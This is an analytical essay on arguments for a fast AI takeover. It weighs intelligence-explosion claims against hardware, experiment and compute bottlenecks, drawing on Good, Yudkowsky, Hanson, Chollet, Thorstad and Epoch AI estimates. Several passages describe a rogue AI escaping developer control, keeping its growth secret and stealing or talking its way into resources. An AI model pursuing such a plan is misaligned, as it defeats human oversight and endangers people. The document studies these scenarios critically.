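# Superhuman Ability and Hardware Limits in Arguments for a Fast AI Takeover

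## The argument for a fast takeover and where hardware enters it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems, pursuing their own ends, take control of the world from humans. Writers disagree about whether it could happen and, if so, how fast. In slow accounts, people give up control gradually over decades, while in fast accounts a system goes from roughly human ability to overwhelming superiority in months, weeks or even days, and people notice too late. The fast accounts rest on the claim that a superhuman system, meaning one better than the best people at a given task, would finish in days what takes people years. Critics object that hardware would limit this speed, because research and engineering require chips, electricity, laboratory equipment and factory time as well as thought, and even a cleverer researcher has to wait for them.

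### Good's argument

The idea goes back to Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good predicted an "explosion" once a machine became good enough to design a better one, and thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. The most quoted version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, its successors could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", a term that now means a process in which AI improves AI, each round faster than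 the last. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

That passage gives no timescale. Good (1962) was a little more definite in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He explained that "explosive" meant far faster than any science had ever moved, and expected fields such as medicine to make "giant strides every month". Later retellings sometimes add speed to the argument itself. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues describe Good's machines as "quickly leaving human intelligence far behind". "Quickly" may well be right, but it does not follow from Good's premises, which would be just as true if each new machine took ten years to build.

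Good did think about hardware, mostly as a cost. The 1962 essay contains an estimate of the price of a machine from the ten billion or so neurons in the human cerebral cortex, each with perhaps a hundred branches, followed by the admission that the estimate might be too high because electronic components would run about a million times as fast as a neuron. In the same essay people teach the machine its own construction and ask it for a design that is cheaper and also larger. Somebody then has to build the larger machine, and Good did not estimate how long that would take. One of the editors of the volume added a doubt in brackets at the end: some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway. (The editor's example was psychical research.)

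### From explosion to takeover

Good's argument ends with machines that are far cleverer than people. The argument for a fast takeover needs further premises, which usually run as follows.

1. AI systems become as good at AI research as the best human researchers.
2. Many copies of these systems go to work on better AI. Each generation does the research better than the one before, so improvements come faster and faster. *Time assumed: one round of improvement is short, and later rounds are shorter.*
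3. After enough rounds the system is superhuman at the tasks that decide conflicts, such as planning, persuasion, breaking into computers and engineering weapons. *Time assumed: the whole climb from human level takes so little time that nobody understands or contains the system on the way up.*
4. The system is a rogue AI, one that pursues its own ends outside its developer's control, and it carries out a plan that leaves it in charge before people can respond. *Time assumed: the plan takes less time than people need to notice, agree on an answer and act.*

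The argument works the same way whether AI matches human researchers in 2027 or in 2060, and forecasters disagree about the date. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think AI systems will likely be able to do almost all of the cognitive work in research within two decades, and possibly well within one. Some current forecasts are much shorter. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports a November 2026 prediction by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI would equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of months and the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier. Even on that forecast, going from matching AI researchers to matching experts in every field could take up to three or four years. Salvaggio doubts that AI is so close to matching the best AI researchers. Developers have trained models hard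 on tasks such as coding, where a computer can check the answer, and Salvaggio argues that gains there do not show progress in the other abilities that self-improvement needs.

The length of one round of AI improving AI depends on what is being improved. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, though adjusting an existing one takes much less. It estimates many months for getting a better chip design into production and years for building a new chip factory. All of these lags might shrink as AI drives technology forward. Many people now speak of "recursive self-improvement" where Good spoke of an explosion, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. In a July 2026 note, two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, point out that some writers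 use the phrase for any feedback from better models to further improvement, while others keep it for feedback strong enough to make growth speed up. Somebody who reports that recursive self-improvement has begun may therefore be making a very modest claim.

The online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a typical source for the claim that a superhuman system would win. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* argues that the laws of physics permit minds that can copy themselves and think tens of thousands of times faster than people, and that strong superiority on only one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage. This claim about what physics permits leaves open how many such minds a given stock of chips could run.

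The last assumption, that humans are slow to respond, has the most support from everyday experience. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. This happened in an emergency, when people were trying to hurry. At that pace, officials could meet many times during a takeover plan that took two years, but one that took a week would be over before their first meeting.

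### What compute is for

Hardware enters the argument chiefly as compute, the amount of calculation that available chips can do. Compute is counted in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one addition or one multiplication. AI developers use training compute to produce a model by adjusting its internal numbers over an enormous quantity of examples and practice tasks. They use experiment compute to try out research ideas, usually on a smaller scale, before committing to a full training run. They use inference compute to run the finished model, and the amount available determines how many copies can work at once and how fast each works.

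The training runs that outsiders tend to notice are the smaller part of research spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went into the final training of released models. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and other research. At two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they found that final training's share was about 12% and 23%. These are shares of money, and the shares of computation may differ because experiments keep chips less busy than training runs do. Research also competes with customers for compute. OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

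The competition matters for the takeover argument because all three uses draw on much the same chips. If a developer (or a rogue AI) fills a data centre with copies of an AI researcher, those copies have nowhere to run their experiments. The chips also sit in very large, visible places. The largest AI data centre in November 2026 is the New Carlisle site that Anthropic and Amazon use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that the site can supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computing hardware. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI works largely from satellite pictures and permits, and expects about four in five of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

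Growth in AI's total research effort has so far depended heavily on growth in hardware. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that, on the trends of early 2025, this effort would grow at least 25-fold a year once AI had matched human researchers, while human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They multiply a 2.5-fold yearly increase in inference compute by a roughly tenfold yearly gain in how efficiently models run. They tie the tenfold gain to two trends in training, a 4.5-fold yearly increase in physical computation and a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms. With hardware held fixed, the same accounting leaves roughly the threefold gain from algorithms, or about ninefold if it includes the improvements developers make after the main training run. The debate over a software intelligence explosion, meaning one driven by better algorithms alone, is about whether AI could accelerate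 this remaining growth enough to manage without new chips.

### Where a project's time goes

Compute is only one of the things a project has to wait for. It helps to divide the time any piece of research or engineering takes into four parts.

Thinking covers reading, designing, arguing, deciding and writing code. Calculating is waiting for a computer to finish a computation that somebody has already set up, such as a simulation of a new material. Experimenting is waiting for a result that nobody could work out in advance, such as the outcome of a drug trial, a materials test or, in AI research, a trial training run to see whether an idea works. Trial runs happen on chips, but they count as experimenting because their purpose is to find something out. Building is making the physical things a project needs. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest AI data centres go from empty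 land to operation in just under two years.

Suppose now that AI speeds up the thinking and leaves the other three parts alone. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, worked out the consequence in the 1960s for a different case, that of a computer with many processors running a program of which only a part can be shared out among them. Let the whole project take one unit of time, let p be the share of it spent thinking, and let s be the number of times faster the thinking goes. The thinking now takes p/s. Everything else still takes 1 − p. The new total is the sum of the two, and the speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

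total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a ten-year project is 90% thinking, and an AI thinks a thousand times faster than the people who would otherwise have done it, then p = 0.9 and s = 1,000. The denominator is 0.1 + 0.0009 = 0.1009, so the project goes about 9.9 times faster and takes one year and about three days. The thinking takes those three days instead of nine years, and the AI spends the rest of the time waiting. Thinking another thousand times faster would save at most three days, because the total speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − p), which here is 10.

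The result depends very strongly on p:

| Share of time spent thinking (p) | Total speed-up when s = 1,000 | Upper limit for any s | Ten years become (s = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 5 years |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 10 | 1 year |
| 0.99 | 91 | 100 | 40 days |
| 0.999 | 500 | 1,000 | 7 days |

So the formula can still give a time of days, if everything except thinking would have taken only a few days of the ten-year project. Some fields are much closer to this than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect abundant AI labour to speed up mathematics and computer science far more than drug development or high-energy physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

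Critics generally charge that believers in a fast takeover estimate s and then treat it as the speed-up of the whole project. A critic can make this objection while granting nearly everything about ability. For example, Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI*, an essay written against the forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, agrees that AI will soon improve its own algorithms, and that merely thinking faster than people and making fewer mistakes would dramatically affect the world. But it rejects the intelligence explosion because energy and data would run short.

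The general reply is that the other three parts can be shortened too. A superhuman system might find a way to do the calculation with less computing, choose better experiments, or find a design that needs less building. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments, waiting and equipment would hold research back, but they list ways that abundant AI thinking could reduce the delay. AI systems could reanalyze old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into planning the few experiments that matter most. They could also run more experiments in parallel, with people and later robots doing the handling. In the worked example, shortening everything except thinking by a factor of ten would cut the ten-year project to 40 days, and a factor of a hundred would cut it to a week. Most of the dispute about hardware is over how much a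 system could shorten these other parts.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of formula. In Amdahl's formula, a month-long experiment takes a month no matter how much thought goes into it. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard economic model in which extra thought always gets more out of the same equipment, with diminishing returns but no upper limit. They give cognitive work a weight of 70%, based on its rough share of research spending. On their numbers, an 80-fold increase in cognitive work makes technology advance ten times faster at first, even with no additional equipment. With p = 0.7 in Amdahl's formula, the speed-up can't exceed about 3.3. The comparison is rough because a share of spending is not a share of time, but the gap between the two results comes mainly from the formulas' different assumptions about how far thought can replace equipment.

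Even after allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely than not that ten years would bring at least a hundred years' worth of new technology. That is at least ten times the usual pace, but it is an average over all technology, and a takeover is a single project. If the plan needs one slow thing, such as a new factory, fast progress in mathematics won't speed it up. But a system in a hurry would look for a plan with as little waiting as possible.

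## What the word "superhuman" is used to prove

Many arguments use the word "superhuman" to show that a hurried system could find a plan that involves little waiting. Writers use the word to make at least three different claims. A system may be superhuman at a specific, measured task, such as winning at Go. It may be superhuman at every task people do, which is roughly how Good defined his ultraintelligent machine. Or it may be able to do anything the laws of physics allow, including things no person has done. A few matches against champions can show that a program is superhuman at Go, but showing that a system is superhuman at every task would require testing it on a great many, including slow ones. The claim about physics is even harder to support, because the system would still have to work out how to do what is possible in principle and build what it needs with the equipment it has.

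### From one task to all of them

An argument about superhuman ability can easily start with a named task and end without one. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes a passage by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon in which self-improvement begins once programmers build an AI with "a better-than-human capacity for AI design", which is a single task. But Muehlhauser (2012), also written with Salamon, says an intelligence explosion requires "merely that a program self-improve to vastly outperform humans", without naming a task. A program could be the best designer of AI in the world and a mediocre chemist. It might then train a successor that was good at chemistry, but this is a further premise, and the training might need laboratory results that nobody has yet.

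In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad finds a similar flaw in an argument by David Chalmers, also a philosopher. Chalmers holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this example is about design ability, not intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Thorstad also doubts that the difference in design ability was so small.

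The longest jump, from a board game to the limits of physics, comes in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for MIRI, the research institute he had founded. Yudkowsky begins with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and was far better than any human after three days. He sees no strong reason why a general system could not overtake people in the same way at reasoning and scientific investigation. He then imagines an agent that can design proteins to order and so build any molecular machinery "permitted by the laws of physics". Yudkowsky offers this last step as a supposition, and says that he is only testing Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an explosion. But the only evidence he gives in this sequence is AlphaGo Zero's performance at Go.

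Go is also an unusually favourable starting point. Its rules can be fully programmed into a computer, which can then learn by playing and scoring millions of practice games, without running physical experiments or building anything. A system used to find out whether a new drug works has no such complete set of rules. Salvaggio's doubt about the models of 2026, which are very strong at coding, concerns the same difference between tasks that a computer can check and tasks that it cannot.

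In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky objected to an opponent who used the word "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI. He argued that anyone who puts such different things under one word has almost reached the conclusion already. Using "superhuman" for both Go and molecular engineering can create the same problem.

### The chess analogy

The best defence of arguing from general superiority is an analogy with chess. An amateur playing a grandmaster can be confident of losing without knowing how it will happen. Anyone who could predict all of the grandmaster's moves could play as well as the grandmaster. By this analogy, people can predict that a far more capable system would win a conflict with humanity, even if they cannot describe the winning plan.

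This is right about plans. If people cannot think of a way for the system to win, that is only weak evidence that there is none. MIRI gives the example of somebody in 1517 looking at the design of a modern air conditioner. They would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew the relation between pressure and temperature that it depends on.

People can be confident that a much stronger chess player will win because both players see the same board, the rules stay fixed, each side starts with the same pieces, and there is an enormous record of strong players beating weak ones. In games played at odds, the stronger player starts without a piece such as a knight or a rook, and a big enough gap in skill makes up for the loss. But no amount of skill lets a player with only a king win, because a king on its own cannot give checkmate.

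Critics reply that in a real conflict, resources such as chips, money, factories and people willing to carry out instructions are the equivalent of chess pieces. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces a typical version of the fast scenario, in which one AI system and a small supporting team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, like a chess player with very few pieces. The air conditioner example has the same problem. Somebody in 1517 who understood the design perfectly would still have had no electric motor and nowhere to buy the refrigerant.

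MIRI has another chess example that seems to answer this. Garry Kasparov, then the best player in the world, won a game against thousands of people who coordinated in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky concludes that human brains combine badly, so one somewhat better mind can outthink a great many others. That seems a fair conclusion about thinking, but both sides in the game had sixteen pieces and moved equally often, whereas the larger side in a struggle over data centres would have more of everything.

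None of this shows that humans would win. Unlike chess, the real world has no fixed set of legal moves, so a system that starts with little might earn, steal or talk its way into more, and people might not notice for some time that they were in a contest. The important question is then how quickly the system could turn a small stock of resources into a large one. The chess analogy doesn't help answer it, because the analogy is about who will win, not how long the game will take.

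### Hanson's side of the 2008 debate

The economist Robin Hanson pressed this question about resources in a long exchange with Yudkowsky on a blog they shared. They disagreed about "foom", their term for one AI suddenly going from insignificant to powerful enough to beat the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky defines a mind's power as its ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities, such as the few arrangements of parts that make a working car. On his account, the processes and minds that do the searching have stayed almost the same throughout history while their products improved. Natural selection produced ever more complicated animals by much the same process of mutation and selection. Science has advanced enormously, but scientists have the same kind of brain as the first farmers. An AI that could redesign itself would be the first searcher able to improve every level of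 its own search process, so past growth would be a poor guide to what followed. Either the AI would be too weak to improve itself much, or one improvement would lead to another in a cascade. Yudkowsky expected the cascade to carry AIs "to near the limits of their current hardware", which makes the early part of foom a claim about better software on existing chips.

Hanson began with the amount of growth a takeover would need. He measured ability by the total capacity to get things done, something like economic output. The world contains nearly ten billion people and the AI starts out less capable than one of them, so he put the growth at more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings. If it all happened in a week, the AI's capacity would double about every three hours. Yudkowsky answered that he had not meant that. He expected some years of work to bring an AI to the critical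 point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it had nanotechnology, and the rest afterwards. Most of the growth would then come after the AI had found a very fast way to build things, so the claim about better thinking covers only a small part of that growth.

Hanson also tested Yudkowsky's reading of history. If changes in the method of search drive growth, the biggest accelerations should coincide with them. Hanson pointed out that the arrival of humans, farming and industry raised growth rates by similar amounts, and he did not believe that writing had caused farming or that scientific thinking alone had caused industry. He concluded that an AI able to change anything about itself might still lack the wisdom to make useful changes. Yudkowsky objected that output was the wrong thing to measure. A wolf that hunts 20% better but burns 10% more energy is a better design,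 yet the same territory may support fewer such wolves. This is a good reason to distrust counts of people or grain as measures of how well evolution or human thought was working. But a takeover requires the system to affect the world, so Hanson's measure seems more relevant here.

During the debate, Hanson guessed that a future economy run by machine minds might double every week to every month, while today's takes many years. But he found it implausible that one project would pull so far ahead of all the others. His forecasts extend a pattern of past jumps in growth to the next one. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a later reply, asks what rule of inference permits that step when the next jump comes from something as different as AI. The question is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who extends the pattern of AlphaGo Zero.

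The two also disagreed about secrecy. Yudkowsky said his argument would still hold if a foom took two years rather than a week. Hanson replied that if people could see the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that projects have kept secrets for two years. A slower foom therefore makes the takeover depend on whether anyone notices the AI, as well as on its intelligence.

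Hanson and Yudkowsky met again in 2011 to debate, in front of an audience, whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did. Hanson (2011) reports in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that the vote was 45 to 40 for Yudkowsky beforehand and 33 to 32 for Hanson afterwards, and adds that contrarians usually gain votes at such events. Later, in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, Hanson complained that foom was still the main reason for worrying about AI and that almost nobody was examining how likely it was.

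### Chollet, chimpanzees and surroundings

François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the programming tool Keras, doubts that intelligence can grow on its own at all. MIRI quotes at length from his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, which argues that intelligence is always "situational" because a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, other people and a culture. Chollet points out that children who grow up in the wild never acquire human abilities, and that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world and mostly do not solve its biggest problems. He compares improving only the brain to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt while changing nothing else.

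Chollet does not deny that people can speed up research. In AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he says that self-improving systems are real, but that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. In AI Podcast's *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he objects that the idea of an intelligence explosion relies on a definition of intelligence that nobody states. The word "superhuman" has a similar problem.

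MIRI accepts that minds need experience and tools, but questions how much they need. It argues that a system that needs some experience does not necessarily need decades of it, and three days might be enough. The achievements of the cleverest people do not set a limit either, because human brains are all very similar. The mathematician John von Neumann's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's, or ten thousand times faster. Clever agents also look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, which is why the world economy did not stop growing when medieval wheat ran short.

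Yudkowsky also gives a rough number, chosen to illustrate a point and not measured, that helps the critics more than one might expect. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, but who can only work on computers and can't do new experiments in physics or biology. He suggests that AI progress might then go 50 times faster instead of 1,000, because the researchers would have to make do with smaller and quicker trial runs. By Amdahl's formula, this implies that thinking would have taken up about 98% of the time before the speed-up. Ten years of AI research would take about ten weeks, which is still extremely fast, but the overall speed-up is a twentieth of the speed-up in thinking.

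Defenders of a fast takeover most often reply by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Humans share about 95% of their genetic material with chimpanzees and have brains roughly four times as large. Yet humans have been to the Moon, and chimpanzees survive where humans let them. If such a modest change in the brain brought so much power, they argue, a larger change might bring far more. Yudkowsky adds that evolution did not need exponentially more time for each further step, so the returns to better minds were not shrinking on the way to human level. Hanson said he could not follow the inference from brain sizes to AI design. When Yudkowsky pointed to the many visible flaws in human thinking as room for improvement, Hanson replied that noticing a car's bumper is too heavy does not teach anyone how to build a car.

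The comparison rules out the strongest form of Chollet's claim. Chimpanzees live on the same planet with the same raw materials, so surroundings cannot explain the whole difference. It is much weaker evidence about speed. People with essentially modern brains lived as hunters for tens of thousands of years before anybody built a rocket, while their knowledge, tools and population grew. MIRI replies that this was slow because every child has to start from nothing, whereas knowledge held in software can be copied. An AI would also start with everything humans have written down, so it would not have to repeat their discoveries, but making a rocket would still take time. The increase in brain size was also an increase in hardware, which an AI confined to a fixed stock of chips would not get.

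### Thorstad on growth and the burden of proof

Thorstad concedes more than Chollet does. He grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level, and disputes only the predicted growth in intelligence. He defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human and control humanity's future.

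Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow for this. A thousandfold increase in intelligence takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years if intelligence doubles every two years. Advocates therefore tend to assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising and intelligence becomes infinite at a fixed date. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. The model depends on further progress becoming easier as the system becomes more intelligent. Bostrom supports this by pointing to the steady doubling of computing capacity in the past, assuming that roughly constant effort produced it. Thorstad replies that keeping chips improving at the same pace took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

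The chip figures also illustrate Thorstad's general argument that good ideas become harder to find, as do figures from drug research. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, adjusted for inflation. Thorstad expects AI researchers to face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than the researchers. But chips kept improving even as each advance became more expensive, because the number of people working on them grew. An AI that does research adds to the workforce as it improves, so the pace of progress depends on whether the workforce grows faster than ideas become harder to find.

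Thorstad adds bottlenecks of the kind Amdahl's formula describes, and physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and circuits overheat when too much energy passes through them. He also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing capacity. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a 2022 survey in which exponential growth in computing brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

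The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they look. On the rating scale used for players, a lead of 400 points means odds of roughly ten to one, and 800 points roughly a hundred to one. When a player's rating rises linearly, the odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore rise exponentially. Whether progress looks fast or slow depends on the scale, and there is no agreed scale for general intelligence. This weakens the arguments on both sides, since "orders of magnitude more intelligent" has no clear meaning without one.

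Thorstad and Yudkowsky start from nearly opposite positions on who has to prove what. Thorstad considers sustained growth of this kind an extraordinary claim that is improbable at the outset, so its advocates need strong evidence, and showing that physics permits it is not enough. Yudkowsky argues that a week feels short to people, but nothing in nature singles out the human timescale. On a scale from the shortest meaningful time in physics to the age of the universe, the gap between a week and a century is small, so a self-improving AI would probably finish in less than a week or take more than a century. Yudkowsky called this a naive version of the argument. Hanson compared himself to a character in a Monty Python sketch who gives up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is.

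People know a good deal about how AI systems improve, so Yudkowsky's argument lacks the force it would have if they knew nothing. If self-improvement needs even a few three-month training runs in sequence, it will take months whatever the scale of the universe, and anyone forecasting a week has to explain how the system would avoid those runs. Thorstad's burden is therefore heavier on the shortest forecasts than on those of a year or two.

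A takeover might also need much less growth than the singularity hypothesis describes. Thorstad acknowledges newer arguments, such as one by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith, that rely on more ordinary strengths: hacking, money, social influence and access to weapons. He thinks these arguments need more support. If powerful AI emerges slowly, rival projects have time to compete with it and people have time to react. If it is less powerful, someone has to show in detail that those strengths would be enough for a takeover.

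## Thinking speed, copies and the chips they need

An AI no smarter than a good human researcher could still save time by thinking faster than people or by running many copies of itself at once. Both require inference compute, so the time saved depends on how many chips the system has and what kinds of computation those chips do well.

### Bostrom's three forms

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguishes three possible forms of superhuman mind. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, and improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

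Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence (speed, collective or quality) could eventually produce the others, so in the long run all of them could do the same tasks. They would not all save the same amount of time, though. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. A collective does well when a task splits into parts, but its members lose time communicating, and none of them is as fast as a comparable speed superintelligence. Quality has no agreed scale, so hardware calculations have to use speed and the number of copies.

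Bostrom's examples of speed are dramatic. *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a set of notes on the book, quotes his estimate that a simulated human brain running ten thousand times faster than a biological one could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times faster, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. (The thesis would have to be one that needed no experiments.)

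### Neurons and transistors

Speed factors as large as a million come from comparing the parts of brains with the parts of computers. In Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (2018), the neuroscientist Liqun Luo puts a personal computer at about ten billion elementary operations a second and the brain at a thousand at most, so the computer's parts are ten million times faster. Bostrom gives the same ratio. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, in the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accounts for a transistor doing much less than a neuron by assuming that replacing one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in a row. It still arrives at machines that think 10,000 times faster than people.

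Luo notes that brains can still act quickly. A professional tennis player can track a serve, move and swing within a few hundred milliseconds, because enormous numbers of neurons work at the same time and each connects to about a thousand others. Scientific American describes research by Meister and Zheng, who found that human cognition handles only about ten bits of information a second, so human thought does not run at the speed of a neuron either.

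A chip's clock speed is just as poor a guide to how fast an AI thinks. An AI chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second, but *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) notes that a single tick is too short for any useful computation. A language model produces text in tokens, units of about three quarters of a word. Each token depends on the ones before it, and the chips must work through all the model's layers, one after another, to produce it. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 generates 52.8 tokens a second, which is about 19 million clock ticks per token. At that speed, it writes roughly 2,400 words a minute, about six times the 380 words a minute that Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* takes as the speed of human thought.

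Yudkowsky and Soares think physics permits far more than this because the brain does most of its work in parallel. The number of steps that must happen one after another may therefore be small, and transistors could get through them very quickly. But the parallel work needs hardware too. One reader of *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimated the hardware needed to give each of a model's 175 billion connections its own circuit. Such a machine might run one to two million times faster than a brain, but it would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. That is roughly a large data centre's worth of silicon for a single copy, and somebody would have to design and manufacture it first, so a system confined to existing chips can't get million-fold speed this way.

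### The trade between speed and copies

Running a model works like a budget:

copies = available compute / compute per copy

The compute each copy needs is the compute per token multiplied by the number of tokens it produces each second, so doubling the copies' thinking speed should halve the number that a fixed stock of chips can run. In practice, the number often falls by more than half because chips must also move data.

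Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion internal numbers, called weights, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. For each new token, the rack has to move about 500 gigabytes of weights from memory into the circuits that do the arithmetic. This takes 0.87 milliseconds even at the rack's maximum memory bandwidth, or rate of data transfer, of 576 terabytes a second. The transfer takes longer than the arithmetic, so faster arithmetic alone would not make a copy think faster.

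One transfer can serve hundreds of users at once. Epoch AI's idealised formulas give the rack a total output of about 670,000 tokens a second, or 770 per user, when it serves 869 users whose requests have 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With only 100 users, each copy runs about 40% faster, at about 1,090 tokens a second, but the rack's total output drops to 109,000, about a sixth as much.

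Real racks are slower than the formulas imply because every step also has a fixed delay of about five milliseconds, mostly from communication between chips and similar overheads. Epoch AI found this delay by fitting the formulas to 111 benchmark runs. It limits a copy to about 200 steps a second, no matter how few others share the rack. A common technique, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together, can roughly triple the output. A single copy of K2.6 on this hardware would therefore reach at most perhaps 600 tokens a second, about seventy times human thinking speed by word count.

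Customers can already trade quantity of output for speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* runs the same model up to 2.5 times faster at a higher price per token, and OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offers the same speed-up on GPT-5.6 Sol. For Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode cost twice the standard price, according to *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*. If the price reflects the chips used, a developer could make all its copies 2.5 times faster by giving up half its total output. This estimate is rough because prices include profit.

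### How many workers one data centre can run

Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that serves OpenAI, is a convenient example because its chip count is public. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports eight buildings with 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each. The total of 400,000 chips would fill about 5,560 racks of 72. Epoch AI estimates that the site can now supply 824 megawatts to its computing hardware. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has overtaken New Carlisle as the largest site, has about 45% more computing power than Abilene. The number of workers depends on four assumptions.

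1. All the chips run copies of the model day and night, with nothing left over for customers or experiments.
2. A rack running Kimi K2.6 produces 120,000 tokens a second. Epoch AI's estimate is 400,000 for 8,000-token inputs, but coding agents typically work with about 25,000 tokens of input, which cuts output to around 30% of that.
3. A leading model costs four times as much to run per token as K2.6. GPT-5.5 sells for 7.5 times the price, and Epoch AI guesses that about half of what OpenAI charges is profit.
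4. Eight hours of human work takes 2.4 million tokens.

The last number, 2.4 million tokens a day, is the least certain. Epoch AI estimates it in two ways. The first assumes that a person thinks at 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in a working day. The second is based on GPT-5, which typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take people an hour, or between 0.8 and 8 million for a working day. The 2.4 million figure is near the middle of the second range.

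With these assumptions, each rack produces 30,000 tokens a second and the whole site produces about 167 million, or 14.4 trillion a day. At 2.4 million tokens per human workday, Abilene could do the work of about six million people, but only on tasks that the model can do at all.

| Assumption | Value used | Tenfold change | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chips running copies | all | one tenth | 600,000 |
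| K2.6 output per rack, tokens a second | 120,000 | 12,000 | 600,000 |
| Running cost relative to K2.6 | 4 times | 40 times | 600,000 |
| Tokens per human workday | 2.4 million | 240,000 | 60 million |
| Tokens per human workday | 2.4 million | 24 million | 600,000 |

Each of these changes is plausible. Long coding sessions often require agents to keep 128,000 tokens in context, which would cut output per rack by a factor of about twelve. Two unfavourable changes together would leave 60,000 workers. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, it would grow tenfold in just under two years, which could make up for one unfavourable change.

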